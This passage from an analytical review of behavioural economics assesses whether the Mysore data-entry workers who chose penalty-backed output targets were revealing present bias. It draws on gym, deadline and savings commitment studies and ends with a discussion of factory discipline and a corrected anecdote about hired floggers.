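Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?*, show that in a standard quasi-hyperbolic model, people are unlikely to want commitment when the future is somewhat uncertain. This helps to explain why workers hesitated in the evening. But network slowdowns could still occur after the morning choice, so the result also makes take-up of 36 percent harder to explain by present bias alone.

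## Does choosing the contract show a self-control problem?

Some workers may have chosen the dominated contract for reasons other than present bias. Taking their choice as a sign of a self-control problem assumes that:

- they understood the contract
- they did not choose it by mistake or to please the managers
- they wanted to change how hard they would work later, rather than to impress the firm or enjoy hitting a target
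- the benefit they expected was worth the risk of losing half a day's pay

If all this is right, the workers with the largest self-control problems should also have set targets most often.

### Confusion and error

Confusion about the rules probably doesn't explain why workers chose the dominated contract. They had tried it during training, and the 79 who took a quiz on the contracts scored 93 percent on average. Workers with higher scores were, if anything, slightly more likely to set a target. Take-up rose by about 3 percentage points with each additional year of education, and it showed no clear overall decline over months of daily choices.

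But a worker can understand the rules and still misjudge what the contract is worth to her. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested for such errors among 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between $80 outright and $80 only if they visited the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. They also made the same choice with the condition reversed, so that the second option paid only if they visited *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times.

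Between 32 and 64 percent of people, depending on the threshold, took the contract to exercise more, and 27 to 34 percent took the contract to exercise less. About half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less, which penalized exercising and so was no use to someone trying to make herself exercise.

The researchers think people make random errors in valuing such contracts. If hardly anyone has a real use for a contract, these errors can only raise take-up, because it cannot fall below zero. People prone to large errors will tend to accept both kinds of contract, which explains the overlap. A general willingness to accept new offers would have the same effect.

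Carrera and colleagues also separately measured how much people wanted to change their behaviour. Someone who expects to visit the gym eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she values it at more, she must want the extra motivation to go. On average, participants valued each additional visit by their future selves at $1.78, so many were somewhat aware of a self-control problem. But those who most wanted the extra motivation were hardly more likely to take a commitment contract. When the researchers told some participants that members tend to overestimate their future visits, those participants valued the motivation more but became less likely to take contracts to go more.

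People also accept commitments that do not help them. In the proofreading experiment mentioned earlier, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) found that students did better with intermediate deadlines, especially evenly spaced ones that the researchers imposed. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the experiment with 124 participants and doubled the payments and fines. About nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines set binding ones, risking a $2 fine for each day they were late. Neither these deadlines nor imposed ones had a detectable effect on the number of errors participants found, their lateness or their pay. The original instructions were unavailable, so the replication was not exact, and even the group that submitted the most tasks submitted only about half of them. However, an almost identical run with 120 participants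 a year earlier gave nearly the same results.

The gym members made their choices in one sitting, whereas the average Mysore worker had about 40 chances to set a target and could see the results in her pay. Carrera and colleagues think this difference may be important. They note that early choices in Mysore also seem to reflect errors, and that choosing the contract became linked to signs of time inconsistency only as workers gained experience.

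Some of the take-up that the model cannot explain persisted as workers gained experience, though. After the first month, workers with small payday effects still set a target in 23 percent of offers, compared with 32 percent for those with large effects, counting absences as refusals. Some workers with small effects may have had self-control problems that the noisy payday measure missed. But they also had little reason to stop setting targets, because they missed only 0.8 percent of them and a miss cost about Rs 80. Setting a target therefore cost them less than one rupee a day on average. A contract that cut pay for typing *too much* would have shown how many workers accepted offers indiscriminately, but Kaur and colleagues never offered one.

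### Pleasing the managers, or enjoying the target

Some workers may have set targets because they thought the managers wanted them to, or because they hoped to look capable. Against the second explanation, Kaur and colleagues point out that the firm could see everyone's output directly. A worker who types fast without the threat of a penalty is at least as impressive as one who needs it. The job was also a single engagement with no reference letter, so workers had little to gain from making a good impression. Neither motive explains why workers with large payday effects set more targets.

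Workers may also have chosen the contract because they enjoyed having a goal, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Typing is monotonous, and reaching a target might be satisfying in itself. Kaur and colleagues concede that their data cannot separate this satisfaction from the threat of lost pay. But they argue that enjoying a goal would not explain why output rose before paydays, or why the workers who showed this rise also tended to choose the contract.

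This reply is good but not conclusive. Some people may speed up as they approach any milestone, whether a target or a payday, without discounting the future inconsistently. A target with no penalty would have been a useful comparison. If it had raised output as much as the dominated contract did, the penalty would have been unnecessary. But workers looking for a challenge would probably have set harder targets, since the average chosen target was only about half of normal output.

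### Is the risk worth taking?

Laibson (2015) argues in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* that even people who know they are present-biased often have good reason not to bind themselves. In his model, a person has one task to do, such as joining a workplace pension plan. The effort costs her $20 on average, but ranges from $0 to $40 on any given day, depending on how busy she is. Each day of delay costs her another $5, and her beta is 0.7. She can commit in advance to doing the task on the first day or leave the date open.

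If she commits, the task costs her $20 on average, because she must do it however busy she is. If she leaves the date open, in the model she waits for a day when the effort costs less than about $14.70, and her total cost, including the cost of delay, averages about $16. Without present bias, she would accept any day when the effort cost less than $20, and her total cost would average $15. Procrastination therefore costs her about $1, while committing to avoid it would cost her about $4 more than leaving the date open.

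People who underestimate their own present bias see even less reason to commit. Laibson also finds that charging $5 for the commitment removes most of the remaining demand. He concludes that present bias leads to commitment only in special cases, although free or nearly free commitments may attract some people. In the laboratory experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, commitment was popular when it was free but not when participants had to pay.

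The dominated contract in Mysore had no fee, but workers who chose it risked earning less if they missed the target. In the earlier numerical example, a miss left the planning self worse off by about 0.5, so a 1.5 percent chance of a miss was enough to cancel the gain from setting a target. The table extends this calculation to other values of beta.

| Beta | Inconsistency (1/β − 1) | Gain from a target that is always met | Miss rate that cancels the gain |
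|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 18% | 0.004 | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 0.007 | 1.5% |
| 0.74 | 35% | 0.013 | 2.6% |
| 0.64 | 56% | 0.026 | 5.2% |
| 0.59 | 69% | 0.035 | 7.0% |

Overall, workers missed 2.6 percent of their chosen targets. Kaur and colleagues infer an average inconsistency of 18 percent, and at that level the contract would be worth choosing only if workers missed fewer than 0.8 percent. The 18 percent figure is a lower bound, so the average worker may still have gained from the contract, but only if her true inconsistency was about twice as large.

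Workers with large payday effects had a better reason to take the risk. They missed 5.2 percent of their targets, but their net rise in output implies an inconsistency of at least 70 percent, enough to make a miss rate of about 7 percent worthwhile. The other workers had no detectable gain in output, so even a small risk is hard to justify as a means of self-control. These comparisons are rough, because the example assumes a target above normal output and most real targets were lower. The example also leaves out some effects of bad luck, such as having to stay late to reach a target after the network slows down.

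People in other settings have often chosen commitments that did them little good. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered savers in the Philippines an account that required regular deposits, with a penalty they chose themselves if they stopped. Of those who opened one, 55 percent defaulted, more than half of them immediately after opening it. The penalties were about a day's wage, and John suggests that many clients chose one too weak to make them save, so they paid it and gained almost nothing. She describes the Mysore experiment as a notable exception to a pattern of poor follow-through, and points to its large fixed penalty and the workers' cautious targets.

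A change in behaviour does not prove that a commitment has made someone better off. In the gym experiment, making the $80 payment conditional on 12 or more visits raised attendance by 3.5 visits. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who took the contracts to go more lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, judged by their own long-run preferences. A simple payment per visit would have raised attendance by as much and done more good. In Mysore, workers offered a choice of target earned slightly more even after penalties. That is more encouraging, but they also typed more, and the experiment did not measure how much they disliked the extra effort.

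### Do the people with the largest problems commit most?

The link between payday effects and take-up is the best reply to most of these objections, because random errors and a wish to please would not normally produce it. Other experiments have had mixed results. Carrera and colleagues report that Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger also found more demand for commitment among people who showed more time inconsistency. But Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019) found less demand among such people.

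In John's experiment, present bias alone did not predict who opened an account. Among people with the same degree of present bias, those who were more aware of it were less likely to open one. Those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less often. John argues that sophisticated savers realized they would need a large penalty and were wary of it, while partly naive savers thought a small one would do.

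The different designs could explain the different results. In Mysore, the penalty was always half a day's pay, which in the numerical example is enough to enforce a useful target unless beta is below about 0.31, so a sophisticated worker had less reason to fear it would be too weak. But if take-up can be a sign of awareness in one experiment and of partial naivety in another, researchers can infer little from it without separately measuring the self-control problem.

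The separate measure in Mysore, the payday effect, is noisy, which casts doubt on the finding that the option to set a target helped less near payday. Kaur and colleagues sorted workers using only a few paydays under the control contract, and those same paydays formed part of the baseline for that test. The apparent decline could therefore be regression to the mean, in which unusually high or low measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

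The published estimates fit this explanation closely. After the first month, the group with large payday effects earned Rs 33 more on paydays than on other days under the control contract. The difference was about zero when these workers had the option to set a target, and also when the researchers imposed one. In the group with small payday effects, workers with the option earned about Rs 9 more on paydays. So the difference between the groups disappeared on the days that Kaur and colleagues had not used to sort the workers.

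Targets could have caused some of this change, because the model predicts that they help most when payday is far away. But the workers with large payday effects set a target only about a third of the times they were offered one. The rest of the time, they worked under the control contract and should have shown their usual payday effect. For the average effect to be zero, they would have had to earn *less* on paydays than on other days when they had a target, which the model does not predict. Regression to the mean therefore probably explains much of the apparent decline in the option's effect near payday.

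The link between payday effects and take-up holds up despite this criticism, because workers chose their targets on other days and the gap in take-up is about three times its standard error. Kaur and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse, grouping workers by how often they set targets. Those who set them more often than average had steeper rises in output before payday, by roughly 10 to 17 percent on the last three days. This result was clear only when the researchers compared proportional changes in output, but it does not depend on grouping workers by a few control paydays.

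### From targets to factory discipline

If workers want help with self-control, some ordinary workplace discipline may benefit them. Kaur and colleagues raise this possibility when discussing the economic historian Gregory Clark's article *Factory Discipline* (1994). Before factories adopted strict rules, many textile workers rented space in a workshop and chose their own hours. They often took Monday off and worked long days on Thursday and Friday. Factory owners later fined or dismissed workers for talking, whistling or looking out of the window.

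Clark noted that these rules often covered workers on piece rates, who already lost pay when they slacked. Of 32 linen mills in Belfast in the 1890s, 21 locked out pieceworkers who arrived a few minutes late, even though the mills also lost those workers' output for the day. He concluded that workers had "effectively hired the capitalists to discipline and coerce them". Other scholars, including E. P. Thompson and Stephen Marglin, have argued that capitalists imposed discipline on workers, who may have had little choice after enclosure took away their land.

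The Mysore experiment gives Clark only limited support. Unlike mill workers, its workers could refuse the penalty every time the firm offered it. When the researchers imposed targets, workers typed more but did not earn detectably more. In the final survey, about a quarter of workers disagreed that it would be good to have rules against absence.

Kaur and colleagues are cautious here too, calling the wider possibilities speculative. Firms cannot easily tell which applicants are present-biased, so they may offer everyone terms designed for people who need discipline. Time-consistent workers may then have to accept riskier pay, costly monitoring or lower wages. The researchers therefore see no reason to assume the resulting jobs are efficient, and think limits on working hours or monitoring could make people better off.

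Discipline might also benefit workers who would never ask for it. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, notes that firms use many deadlines, progress reports and attendance rules but rarely mention them when recruiting. He suggests that people choose employers by how well existing workers have done, rather than by predicting their own future effort. Firms whose rules raise output and pay can then attract even naive workers. If so, accepting a strict job doesn't show that a worker wants commitment, and a worker in Mysore who turned down a target might still do better with discipline.

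"Self-Control at Work" also illustrated its discussion of discipline with a quotation, attributed to the economist Steven Cheung, about oarsmen on the Yangtze who jointly owned their boat and hired a man to flog them. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2022), in *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them?*, showed that the quotation does not appear in Cheung's article. Cheung had written only that a group of men towing a boat along a river agreed to have someone hired to whip them.

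Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2022) supplied the correct quotation in *Erratum* and wrote that the mistake did not affect the substance of their paper. Gelman objected in *The Journal of Political Economy published this correction* that if a true story would have helped the argument, it should matter that the story was false. None of the experiment's results depend on the story, but it was the paper's only example of workers directly hiring someone to discipline them. The correct version is hardly better evidence, because Cheung has said that he heard it from his mother on a wartime river journey when he was seven, and that she may have invented it to entertain him.
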